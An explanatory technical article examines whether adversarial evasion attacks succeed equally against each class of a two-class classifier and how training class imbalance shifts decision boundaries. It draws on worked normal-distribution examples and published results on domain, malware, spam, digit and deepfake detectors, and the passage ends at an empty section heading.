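# Whether adversarial attacks succeed equally against every class, and how class imbalance in training data affects vulnerability

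## Background: two-class classifiers, evasion attacks and class ratios

A two-class classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into one of two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. An evasion attack changes an input after training has ended so that the classifier mislabels it, without altering the classifier itself. Small changes can fool classifiers of very different designs, but most studies report only how often an attack worked over a whole test set, not how often it worked on each category. That overall rate also does not show how the attack's success depends on the training data, which in practice often contain far more examples of one category than of the other.

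A company can use a detector to screen the web domains its computers contact. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) uses such data from a large enterprise network, with 225,303 benign domains and 1,730 malicious ones, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The owner of a malicious domain wants the detector to label it benign, and can try to achieve this by generating extra connections to the domain or waiting until its registration looks old. Another attacker might want the detector to label a harmless domain malicious so that the company blocks it. If both attackers can make changes of the same size, does one have an easier job? Would the answer be different if the detector had been trained on as many malicious domains as benign ones?

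The first question is whether attack success depends on the attack direction, meaning the input's true class and the class the attacker pushes it into. The second is whether it depends on the class ratio of the training set. The minority class has fewer training examples than the majority class. A ratio of 20/80 means 20% minority and 80% majority, and security papers often write such ratios in the form 1:50. "Attacking the minority class" always means starting from minority inputs. The two questions can have different answers, since attacks could succeed more often against one class even when both have equal numbers of training examples, and an imbalanced training set could make a classifier more vulnerable in both directions.

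### Score, threshold and decision boundary

Most two-class classifiers compute a score g(x) from the features of an input x and compare it with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, label the malicious class +1 and the legitimate class −1. They set the threshold at zero, so a negative score gives the label −1 and any other score gives +1. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs labelled malicious from those labelled legitimate.

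In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, g(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is then a flat surface, and the straight-line distance from an input to it is |g(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector w. Changing b moves the boundary towards one class and away from the other without tilting it, and moving the threshold has the same effect. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) notes that inputs close to the boundary tolerate less noise than inputs far from it. So when one class is easier to attack, one possible reason is that more of its correctly classified inputs lie close to the boundary.

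### The attack as an optimisation under a budget

An attacker with no limits would always win, for instance by replacing every feature of a malicious domain with the features of a benign one. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, state the attacker's problem for two classes roughly as follows:

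maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, y is the true label, and ε is the budget. L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Demontis and colleagues use L = −y·g(x′), which covers both attack directions because a larger loss means a lower score for a malicious input (y = +1) and a higher score for a legitimate one (y = −1). With many classes, an attacker can aim for a particular wrong label or settle for any wrong label. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that these are the same attack when there are two classes, since there is only one wrong label.

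According to Biggio and colleagues, an attacker has reason to push the score as far as possible because a defender can adjust the threshold slightly to defeat an input that barely crosses the boundary.

The budget needs a measure of distance, and the choice depends on the task. The maximum norm caps the change to each feature, so no pixel in an image changes by more than ε. The Euclidean norm caps the overall length of the change. A count caps the number of features altered, which suits a spammer swapping words. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that the change does not always have to be small. A malware author mainly needs the altered program to remain harmful. Features can also depend on one another. The average number of connections per computer must equal the total divided by the number of computers, so an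 attacker cannot alter just one of these figures. Because of such constraints, an equal ε in both directions does not necessarily mean equal effort. Chernikova and Oprea, for example, let the attacker add events to the network logs but not delete any.

The standard one-step attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

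x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each feature would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear score, this shifts g by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the largest shift possible within the same maximum-norm budget. Suppose a detector has three features with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The attack can then move any score by 0.1. A malicious domain with a score of 0.08 drops to −0.02 and is classified as benign, while one with a score of 0.3 is still classified as malicious. A benign domain at −0.08 can likewise be pushed to 0.02 and classified as malicious. An attack on a linear classifier can therefore shift scores equally far in either direction, so any difference in vulnerability between the classes must come from how far their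 scores lie from zero.

Neural networks are nonlinear, so a gradient taken at x can be misleading a little further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one and recomputes the gradient at each. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. Testers often restart it from several random points in that region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the usual test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and they conjecture that attacks relying on gradients alone will not do much better.

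That is a conjecture about one family of attacks. Carlini and colleagues stress that the true worst case is usually intractable to compute, so a failed attack does not show that no successful change exists. This can also distort comparisons between classes. If the attack's search gets stuck more often when it starts from one class, that class will look safer than it is.

### Surrogate and victim

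FGSM and PGD both need the gradient of the classifier under attack, called the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim and can compute this gradient directly. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute, called a surrogate, compute the attack on it, and submit the altered input to the victim. If the victim mislabels the input too, the attack has transferred. The surrogate's training data might come from a similar source, such as another collection of spam and legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can query the victim should label these data with the victim's answers, so that the surrogate imitates the victim's mistakes as well.

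Transfer attacks complicate the question of class imbalance, because the surrogate and the victim have separate training sets, each with its own class ratio. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) points out that a real attacker seldom knows the victim's ratio, and that the victim's owner may have deliberately changed it by adding or removing examples. A low success rate is also harder to interpret than in the white-box case, because the victim may resist the attack well or the surrogate may be a poor copy of it.

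### Two ways to count success for each class

The class-wise attack success rate is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels after the attack, out of those in the class that it labelled correctly before. Class-wise robust accuracy is the share of all inputs in the class that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. An input that the classifier mislabelled before the attack is excluded from the first measure and counts as a failure in the second. The table uses invented counts for a detector tested on 500 domains of each class.

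| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Domains tested | 500 | 500 |
| Correct before the attack | 400 | 480 |
| Correct before, wrong after | 200 | 240 |
| Correct before and after | 200 | 240 |
| Attack success rate | 200/400 = 50% | 240/480 = 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 200/500 = 40% | 240/500 = 48% |

The class gap is the difference between the two classes on a stated measure. Here it is zero for attack success and eight points for robust accuracy. Among domains the detector classifies correctly, the attack succeeds equally often against both classes, but the detector already missed a fifth of the malicious domains before the attack. Robust accuracy equals the accuracy before the attack times one minus the attack success rate, which for malicious domains is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

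Not all papers use these denominators. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) counts only malware that the detector had caught, which separates the effect of the attack from ordinary misses. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides successful evasions by all the files submitted. For the table above, that method gives 200/500 (40%) for malicious domains and 240/500 (48%) for benign ones. The benign class now appears more vulnerable, even though the malicious class had lower robust accuracy and the attack success rate was the same for both. A claim that one class is more vulnerable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

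A formula from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, shows where the disagreement comes from. They split the robust error of a class, which is one minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share that lies close enough to the boundary for an attack to flip it. In the table, the malicious class has a robust error of 60% (20% natural plus 40% boundary), and the benign class has 52% (4% natural plus 48% boundary). If a new training ratio made a detector miss more malicious domains with no attack, robust accuracy on that class could fall even though the attack had become no more effective.

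Models trained at different class ratios will detect different malicious files, so their attack success rates describe different sets of files and are hard to compare. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* addresses this by attacking only the files that every model under comparison detects. This makes the rates comparable, but the shared set contains only the most confidently detected malware and excludes the borderline files, where one might expect the models to differ most.

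All of these rates can be computed for either class. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) states that its evasion rate applies to both altered benign files and altered malware. But many security studies measure only the malicious class, so their results cannot show a difference between the classes.

### Three ratios, and what overall accuracy hides

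"Imbalanced data" can refer to the training set, the test set, or the mix of inputs that attackers submit. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, model these separately. In their spam example, the training and test sets keep the class shares of the collected data, while the attacker alters every spam message and no legitimate one. Experiments on the class ratio usually change only the training set. Chernikova and Oprea trained detectors at ratios from 1:1 to 1:50, but tested them on 500 domains of each class and attacked only malicious ones. Alecci and colleagues varied the training split from 50/50 to 20/80, kept the test set balanced, and attacked equal numbers of images from both classes.

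Of the three, only the training ratio can change the classifier. The test ratio affects any average over both classes and how precisely an experimenter can measure each one. With 20 minority inputs, for example, each input changes the measured rate for that class by five percentage points, which is why statistical tests are useful. What attackers submit determines which class's figure matters to the system's operator.

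Overall accuracy, the number of correct labels divided by the number of inputs, can hide errors on the smaller class. On the 227,033 domains in the opening example, a program that labelled every domain benign would be right 99.2% of the time but would detect no malicious domains. An attack could get every malicious domain past a perfect detector and lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

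Robustness figures behave the same way. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) shows that the overall value of one robustness score is exactly the average of its class values, each weighted by that class's share of the test inputs. The same is true of robust accuracy. The detector in the table has an overall robust accuracy of 44% on its balanced test set. If the test set had 50 benign domains for every malicious one, the figure would rise to 47.8%, almost the benign value, with the same detector and attack.

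## Why unequal class counts can expose the smaller class

Suppose a company trains its detector on 50 benign domains for every malicious one. The usual argument that this makes the malicious class easier to attack has three premises:

1. Training that minimises average error moves the decision boundary towards the minority class.
2. Minority inputs then lie closer to the boundary than majority inputs do.
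3. A fixed perturbation budget then carries more of them across.

All three hold in a simple model with one score and two bell curves, but each can fail when the data or the training differ from that model.

### A worked example with two curves

Suppose the scores of majority inputs are normally distributed with mean −2 and the scores of minority inputs are normally distributed with mean +2, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier labels an input "minority" when its score is above a threshold t. Because the two distributions overlap, every threshold produces some errors.

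Raising t slightly corrects the majority inputs whose scores lie just above it and loses the minority inputs in the same place. At the best threshold these gains and losses cancel:

majority share × e^(−(t+2)²/2) = minority share × e^(−(t−2)²/2)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(majority share / minority share) = [(t+2)² − (t−2)²] / 2 = 4t

so t = ln(majority share / minority share) / 4. The threshold is 0 for equal classes, 0.35 at 20/80 and 0.98 at 1:50. In the last case it has moved almost halfway from the midpoint to the minority mean.

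An attacker with a budget of 1 can move any score by 1 in either direction. The classifier labels a minority input correctly if its score is above t, and still does so under attack if the score is above t + 1. The shares of minority inputs that meet these two conditions are Φ(2 − t) and Φ(1 − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The attack success rate on the minority class is therefore 1 − Φ(1 − t)/Φ(2 − t). The majority formula is the same with +t in place of −t. At 1:50, the classifier labels 84.7% of minority inputs correctly before the attack and 50.9% after it, so the attack succeeds on 1 − 50.9/84.7, or 40%, of those correctly labeled inputs.

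| Class ratio | Threshold | Minority correct, before / after | Minority attack success | Majority correct, before / after | Majority attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 97.7% / 84.1% | 14% | 97.7% / 84.1% | 14% |
| 20/80 | 0.35 | 95.1% / 74.3% | 22% | 99.1% / 91.1% | 8% |
| 1:50 | 0.98 | 84.7% / 50.9% | 40% | 99.9% / 97.6% | 2% |

The curves and the attack are the same in every row. Only the threshold differs.

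Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) derive the minority-class errors for a version of this model with any number of features in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*. With one feature and the values above, their formulas give the minority figures in the table. They also trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on simulated data with two features and class ratios of 1:1, 1:2 and 1:5. Accuracy on the minority class fell as the imbalance grew, both with and without an attack.

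### How far the boundary moves

Shifting the threshold lowers the average error. Among 5,100 domains, 100 of them malicious, the detector mislabels about 2 malicious domains and 114 benign ones with the threshold at 0. With the threshold at 0.98, it mislabels about 15 malicious domains and 7 benign ones, which cuts the total by about four fifths.

The average error under attack starts at 15.9%. It falls to 3.3% when each class is weighted by its share of the training set, but rises to 25.8% when both classes are weighted equally. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this discrepancy. With two classes, the equally weighted error exceeds the training-weighted error by (½ − minority share) × (minority error − majority error). They point out that an attacker can ignore class frequencies and deliberately target the rare class.

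The boundary moves farther when the classes overlap more. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the errors for normally distributed classes with any means and the same covariance. In its formula, the shift is the logarithm of the class ratio divided by the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations. That distance is 4 in the example. If the means were at −4 and +4, a ratio of 1:50 would move the threshold by only 0.49, and an attack with a budget of 1 would succeed against 0.6% of minority inputs and 0.02% of majority inputs. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) includes a theorem that the difference in error between the classes is larger when the data are hard to separate.

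The effect of the class ratio also depends on the shape of the curves. Hu and colleagues found that the ratio plays a fundamentally different role when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. For example, if the two classes follow Cauchy curves, which are bell-shaped with very heavy tails, centred at −2 and +2 with a scale of 1, no score is more than about 18 times as likely under the minority curve as under the majority curve. At a ratio of 1:50, the rule with the lowest average error therefore labels everything "majority". That leaves no boundary to shift and no correctly classified minority inputs to attack.

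### The maximum-margin objection

So far the classes have overlapped, so some errors were unavoidable and the position of the boundary determined which ones. Large models often fit their training data perfectly, leaving no training errors to trade off. When the training data are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the two classes, many boundaries have zero training error. These boundaries cannot be ranked by average training error alone.

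Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on classes that a linear boundary can separate. They proved that gradient descent, with no penalty on large weights, approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible. The loss on a training point is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the point's score, counted as positive when the label is right. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Once the scores are large, the loss is close to e^(−u), which falls so quickly that the points nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient and therefore determine the direction the weights approach.

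The maximum-margin separator ignores how often each point is repeated. Fifty copies of a point with score u contribute 50e^(−u) to the loss, the same as one copy with a score lower by ln 50, or 3.9. That difference is big when typical scores are around 4 but negligible when they are around 400. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, note that giving a class more weight does not change the maximum-margin solution either. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that when linear classifiers are trained well past zero training error, class weights and constants added to the scores inside the loss have no effect on the separator's final direction. Multiplying the two classes' scores by different factors does change it, because this leads to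 a separator with unequal margins.

Why should a 1:50 training set shift the boundary at all if the limit does not depend on the number of copies of each point?

One answer is that training rarely reaches the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this late stage as the weights growing while their direction slowly rotates. Practical training also often breaks the theorem's conditions. A lasting penalty on large weights generally leads to a different solution, and so can adaptive methods such as Adam. The proof covers scores with no constant term b. Adding b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 penalises the size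 of b too, so the limit is not exactly the maximum-margin boundary in the original space.

### Equal margins in training, unequal margins afterwards

A maximum-margin separator is equally far from the nearest training point of each class, but attackers start from new inputs, and those from the smaller class can be closer to the separator. A larger sample is likely to include more extreme points, so the majority sample tends to reach further towards the other class than the minority sample does. This shifts the midpoint between the samples, where the separator lies, towards the minority class.

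In a one-feature example, the majority class is normally distributed around −4 and the minority class around +4, both with a standard deviation of 1, so samples of 5,000 majority and 100 minority points usually separate. On average, the highest majority point lies about 3.68 standard deviations above its class mean, at −0.32, and the lowest minority point lies about 2.51 below its class mean, at 1.49. The maximum-margin threshold is halfway between these points, at 0.58, and both classes have a training margin of 0.9. On new inputs, an attack that can shift the feature by up to 2 succeeds against about 8% of the minority class and 0.5% of the majority class. With equally large samples, the threshold would be near 0 and both rates near 2%.

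Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, prove that such a shift occurs with normally distributed data but need not occur when the data have hard edges. If both classes are spread evenly over an interval, even a modest sample comes close to the end of the interval, and further majority points cannot go past it, so the boundary stays near the middle whatever the class ratio. To see which case is more realistic, they plotted the main features that a neural network had extracted from photographs of birds. The distributions had tails and did not look uniform.

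Real classifiers use many features, which gives the effect another source. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 points, 15% of them in the minority class, with 4,000 features each, and fitted the maximum-margin separator. With that many features, the separator can fit chance patterns in individual training points, which pushes those points out to the margin. More than half of the minority training points sat exactly at the margin. New points do not share those chance patterns, and their scores followed two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, with the minority curve closer to the boundary.

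Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by a limited capacity for overfitting that the two classes share. Pushing the minority points out to the margin uses little of this capacity because there are few of them, so the best solution pushes them further than the majority points. In the limit of many points and features, the scores of new inputs have means ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the minority class and −ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the majority class, where ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the true class means, ρ measures how well the learned direction matches the true one, and β₀ is negative. This is the same as the two-curve example, with −β₀ as the threshold.

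Their theory covers ordinary errors rather than attacks, but a Euclidean budget of ε moves these scores by exactly ε, so the attack success rates follow from the same curves. They also found the pattern when they trained a linear classifier on imbalanced samples from three real datasets: gene activity in blood cells, images of dogs and deer, and film reviews with 2% negative examples. The minority class had the lower test accuracy each time.

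Two further results suggest that classes of unequal size should not have equal margins. Cao and colleagues bound the error of each class by a quantity proportional to 1/(margin × √n), where n is the number of training examples in that class. For two classes, the sum of the bounds is smallest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), so at a class imbalance of 1:50 the minority margin should be about 2.7 times the majority margin. They say this upper bound may be loose, and a tighter one would change the exponent to −1/3 and the factor to 3.7. Kini and colleagues calculate actual errors rather than bounds, for normally distributed data with a 5% minority class. Giving the minority class a suitably larger margin reduced even the average error, the usual standard in training, so the equal-margin boundary was too close to the minority class by that standard.

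### Distance to the boundary in trained networks

The second premise follows from the threshold's shift in the two-curve example. At a class ratio of 1:50, the threshold is 1.02 from the minority mean and 2.98 from the majority mean. If the curves had different widths, the narrower class could be harder to attack even if the threshold were closer to its mean.

For neural networks, these distances have to be measured, and *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) does so by plotting the share of each class that lies further than a given distance from the boundary. In a small example with three classes, the classifier was about equally accurate on all of them, but one class was much closer to the boundary than the others. Similar accuracy before an attack therefore doesn't show that classes are similarly far from the boundary.

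In *Adversarial Examples for Good*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer indirect evidence from imbalanced image sets. They ran PGD for a few steps on images from minority classes and kept those that crossed into a majority class. Training the network on these images with their correct labels raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 80.2% on a ten-class set with a 1:100 imbalance. Fewer images crossed as training went on, which fits a boundary that started too close to the minority classes and then moved away. Using nine steps instead of three lowered accuracy to 70.2%, which they attribute to over-correction. However, they attacked only minority images, so the experiment does not compare how far minority and majority images lie from the boundary.

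### How many inputs a fixed budget moves

The third premise depends partly on the size of the budget. At a ratio of 1:50 in the two-curve example, a budget of 0.1 succeeds against 3% of minority inputs and fewer than 0.1% of majority inputs. A budget of 1 succeeds against 40% and 2%, and a budget of 4 against almost 100% and 85%. The class gap in attack success rises from 3 points to 38, then falls to 15. An experiment with a very weak or very strong attack could miss most of the effect.

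The result also depends on how the experimenter measures vulnerability. When both classes follow normal distributions, the attack success rate on the minority class keeps rising as the threshold moves towards that class. The boundary error, measured as a share of the whole minority class, rises from 14% with equal classes to 34% at a ratio of 1:50 and peaks at 38% near 1:400. It then falls because the classifier already gets so many minority inputs wrong that fewer are left to flip.

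All these figures assume the attacker can move scores equally far in both directions, as with a linear score and a simple norm.

### Class ratio and number of minority examples

Removing minority examples from a training set changes both the class ratio and the amount of information about the minority class. In the overlapping two-curve example, the best threshold depends only on the ratio. At 1:50, an ideal fit gives the same threshold for a thousand examples as for a million.

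On separable data both matter. For normal classes with m minority and p majority examples, Chaudhuri and colleagues find that the maximum-margin threshold is off-centre by roughly

ln(p/m) / (2√(2 ln m))

The formula's numerator contains the class ratio, and its denominator contains the minority count. At a ratio of 1:50, the formula gives a shift of 0.64 for 100 minority examples and 0.46 for 10,000, provided the classes are far enough apart to remain separable. Increasing the data a hundredfold therefore reduces the shift by less than a third.

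Lyu and colleagues also analyse severe imbalance, letting the number of features grow along with the sample and the distance between the classes. The outcome depends on the number of features per minority example and the distance between the class means. If there are few features per minority example relative to that distance, the error rates for both classes go to zero despite the imbalance. With more features per example, the unadjusted classifier gets nearly all new minority inputs wrong and nearly all majority inputs right. With more still, no choice of threshold does better than guessing. Under severe imbalance, collecting more minority examples can move a problem from one outcome to another, but adding only majority examples does not.

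Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, tried to separate the effect of class ratio from that of the number of images. They trained networks on three versions of a ten-class image set: the full balanced set, an imbalanced subset, and a balanced subset with the same total number of images as the imbalanced one. All the networks also trained on attacked images. The small balanced set gave lower accuracy than the full one on every class, with and without an attack, because it had less data. With the imbalanced set, accuracy fell from the largest classes to the smallest. Its largest classes were more robust than the same classes in the balanced sets. They had no more images than in the full set, so extra data cannot explain their advantage over it, but a boundary shifted away from them can. The result for the smallest classes is harder to interpret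 because they had both an unfavourable ratio and fewer images than in either balanced set.

Experiments with two classes commonly keep the total number of examples fixed and change the split, which mixes the effect of the class ratio with the effect of having fewer minority examples. A cleaner design would keep the minority examples fixed and vary only the number of majority examples. A second series could hold the ratio fixed and increase the size of both classes.

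### What experiments should find

If the boundary shift is the main cause of minority vulnerability, attacks should succeed more often on the minority class and less often on the majority class as class counts become more unequal. If imbalance made the classifier worse overall, both success rates would rise. Distinguishing these explanations requires attacking both classes.

Ordinary errors should move in the same directions as attack success. In the two-curve example, the minority class's error rate without an attack rises from 2% to 15% as the class ratio goes from 50/50 to 1:50. If a study finds a large rise in attack success on the minority class but no rise in its ordinary errors, the result would need another explanation, unless the classes are so well separated that ordinary errors are rare at any ratio.

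The threshold shift grows with the logarithm of the class ratio, so going from 1:1 to 1:7 moves the threshold as far as going from 1:7 to 1:49. Experiments that stop at a 20/80 split therefore produce only about a third of the shift expected at 1:50, and the gap between classes should be smaller, at 14 points in the example instead of 38.

For transfer attacks, the class ratio in the victim model's training data should matter more than the ratio in the surrogate's. In the two-curve model, changing the ratio moves the threshold but leaves the signs of the weights unchanged, so FGSM would produce the same perturbations from surrogates trained at different ratios. The surrogate's threshold would matter only if the attacker stopped as soon as the surrogate misclassified the input, instead of using the full perturbation budget.

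## Why classes differ even when their counts are equal

The two-curve example gave both classes the same shape, so with equal counts an attack succeeded equally often in either direction. Real classes seldom match so closely. One class's examples may vary more than the other's. Some classes lie close together, as photographs of cats and dogs do. A classifier may also recognise one class by features that an attacker can easily imitate or erase. None of these differences depends on the number of training examples, so they can cause a class gap even when the training set is balanced, or offset one caused by imbalance.

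### A wide class and a narrow class

Suppose the classes have equal counts and still centre on −2 and +2, but the class at +2 has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. With equal counts, the threshold with the lowest average error lies where the two curves have the same height:

e^(−(t+2)²/2) = (1/1.5) × e^(−(t−2)²/(2 × 1.5²))

This gives t ≈ −0.25. An attacker who can move any score by 1 then gets these results:

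| | Wide class (spread 1.5) | Narrow class (spread 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the attack | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Attack success rate | 14.5% | 19.4% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.8% | 77.3% |

Xu and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier for two normally distributed classes of unequal spread makes more ordinary errors on the class with the wider spread. Yet the attack succeeds less often against that class, so a class that is harder to classify is not necessarily easier to attack.

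The reversal comes from the position of the threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint, 0, the attack would succeed against 18% of the wide class and 14% of the narrow one. But the wide class has a long tail that crosses the midpoint. Moving the threshold to −0.25 puts part of that tail on the correct side, which lowers the average error from 5.7% to 5.3% but leaves the threshold closer to the narrow class.

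The difference between the classes also depends on the attack budget. Because the curves have the same height at the threshold, an attack with a budget of 0.1 succeeds against about 1% of each class. Further from the threshold the narrow curve rises faster, so a budget of 2 is enough to succeed against 58% of the narrow class and 39% of the wide one. Robust accuracy is lower for the wide class at budgets below 0.75 and lower for the narrow class above that.

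### Both attack directions on digits and email

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured attacks in both directions on real two-class tasks. They attacked support vector machines, which build the decision boundary from a subset of the training examples called support vectors. In the version they mainly studied, each support vector raises or lowers the score of a new input, and its influence fades with distance as e^(−γ × distance²), so a larger kernel setting γ makes it fade faster. The attack follows the gradient of the score and succeeds if the predicted class changes within 30 steps.

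One of their tasks was to tell 1s from 2s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with roughly equal numbers of each.

| Kernel setting γ | Accuracy before attack | 1→2 success | 2→1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The gap between an attack's success rates against two classes is not a fixed property of the data, because it can change with the classifier's settings. Han and Rubinstein varied one setting while keeping the digits the same, and accuracy barely changed. At 0.05, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17% of the 2s into 1s, a gap of 83 percentage points. The gap was 6 points at 0.01, and it reversed at 0.5, where they also changed the penalty on training errors.

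Against linear support vector machines, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in both directions, but one direction required larger changes to the image. Turning a 1 into a 2 took an average total pixel change of 22.8, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, while turning a 2 into a 1 took 37.5.

Handwritten 1s vary less than most other digits, so these results fit the unequal-spread example, in which the narrow class is easier to attack. The same pattern appeared in a second set of digits, from US postal envelopes, where the attack at a setting of 0.01 turned every 1 into a 0 but only 25.3% of the 0s into 1s. But Han and Rubinstein did not measure spread, so this explanation is a guess.

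Their email data are a more direct reason not to predict vulnerability from imbalance alone. Spambase contains 1,813 spam messages and 2,788 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 39/61, so spam should be easier to attack if the class ratio determines vulnerability. But at a setting of 0.2, the larger class was easier to attack by about 20 points: the attack got 61.7% of legitimate messages labelled as spam and 41.8% of spam labelled as legitimate. In the two-curve model with equal spreads and a budget of 1, a ratio this mild would make the smaller class easier to attack by only about 4 points, which other differences between the classes could easily outweigh. The order also reversed at a setting of 100, where the rates were 9.9% for legitimate messages and 13.3% for spam.

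### Low success can mean a stalled attack

Some of these low rates may be due more to the attack than to the class. When γ is large, each support vector's influence fades so quickly with distance that the score is almost flat between the classes. The gradient there is close to zero, so it gives the attacker little guidance.

Han and Rubinstein illustrate this with two classifiers on a toy dataset, both 100% accurate. With γ at 100, two chosen inputs followed the gradient to the boundary. With γ at 10,000, the same inputs either moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps to reach it. The attack made them less like their own class but no more like the other class.

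A low success rate can be misleading when the attack is weak. On a task with ten digit classes, an attack on the highest class score succeeded about 24% of the time. When Han and Rubinstein targeted the ratio of the two highest scores instead, success against the same classifiers rose to 100%. This fix does not work with two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other and their ratio never changes.

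So the 17% for turning 2s into 1s may understate how vulnerable the 2s are. The linear classifiers offer a fairer comparison because their gradient is the same everywhere and cannot vanish during the attack. On those classifiers, the 2s still needed about 1.6 times as much change as the 1s, which suggests that 2s are harder to turn into 1s than the reverse, but by less than the gap between 17% and 100% implies.

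### Features that are easy to imitate or erase

A detector of computer-generated images can be much easier to fool in one direction than the other, even after training on equal numbers of real and generated images. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector trained on 720,000 images, half of each kind. They flipped only the lowest-order bit of a pixel, which changes its brightness by one level in 255. Flipping it in 1% of the pixels made half of the generated images pass as real. They had to flip it in just under 7% to make half of the real images pass as generated, which they found somewhat surprising.

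*An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021) offers a possible reason, conjecturing that such networks mainly detect artefacts, the traces that image generators leave behind. An attack on a fake only has to disturb those traces, while an attack on a real image has to create some, which is harder.

*RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related difference in general-purpose vision models, which had not learned to separate real images from generated ones. After small, structured changes to the input, the models' internal representations of generated images drifted much further than those of natural images. A detector's class ratio cannot explain this difference. However, drift is not an attack success rate, so the finding supports the direction of Carlini and Farid's result but does not explain its size.

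Two details of their test may have added to the gap. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real images, and a different threshold would have made one direction of attack easier and the other harder. The detector had also learned from one generator's images, while the test images came from several. Fakes from an unfamiliar generator may lie closer to the boundary than the fakes used in training.

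Detectors still have trouble with images from unfamiliar generators. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports tests of twenty detectors on 1,000 real images and 1,000 images from generators outside their training data. Seven recognised at least 96.2% of the real images but no more than 5.5% of the generated ones. One recognised only 14 generated images, so its attack success rate for that class would be calculated from just those 14. PGD then reduced twelve detectors' accuracy to zero and left none above 1.75%. Robust accuracy this low can hardly differ between classes, so the smallest change that fools a detector, which Carlini and Farid measured, would be more useful for comparing the classes.

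When an attacker accepts any wrong label, the resulting labels show which classes are easiest to imitate. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes attacks that pass an image through a small filter, tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, each class would receive 0.1% of them. At the weaker of two distortion levels, 39.1% of the successful attacks on one network produced the label "window screen", perhaps because a filter easily creates a pattern like fine mesh. At the stronger level, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%, so the easiest class to imitate depends on the attack.

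### Strong and weak classes in balanced image sets

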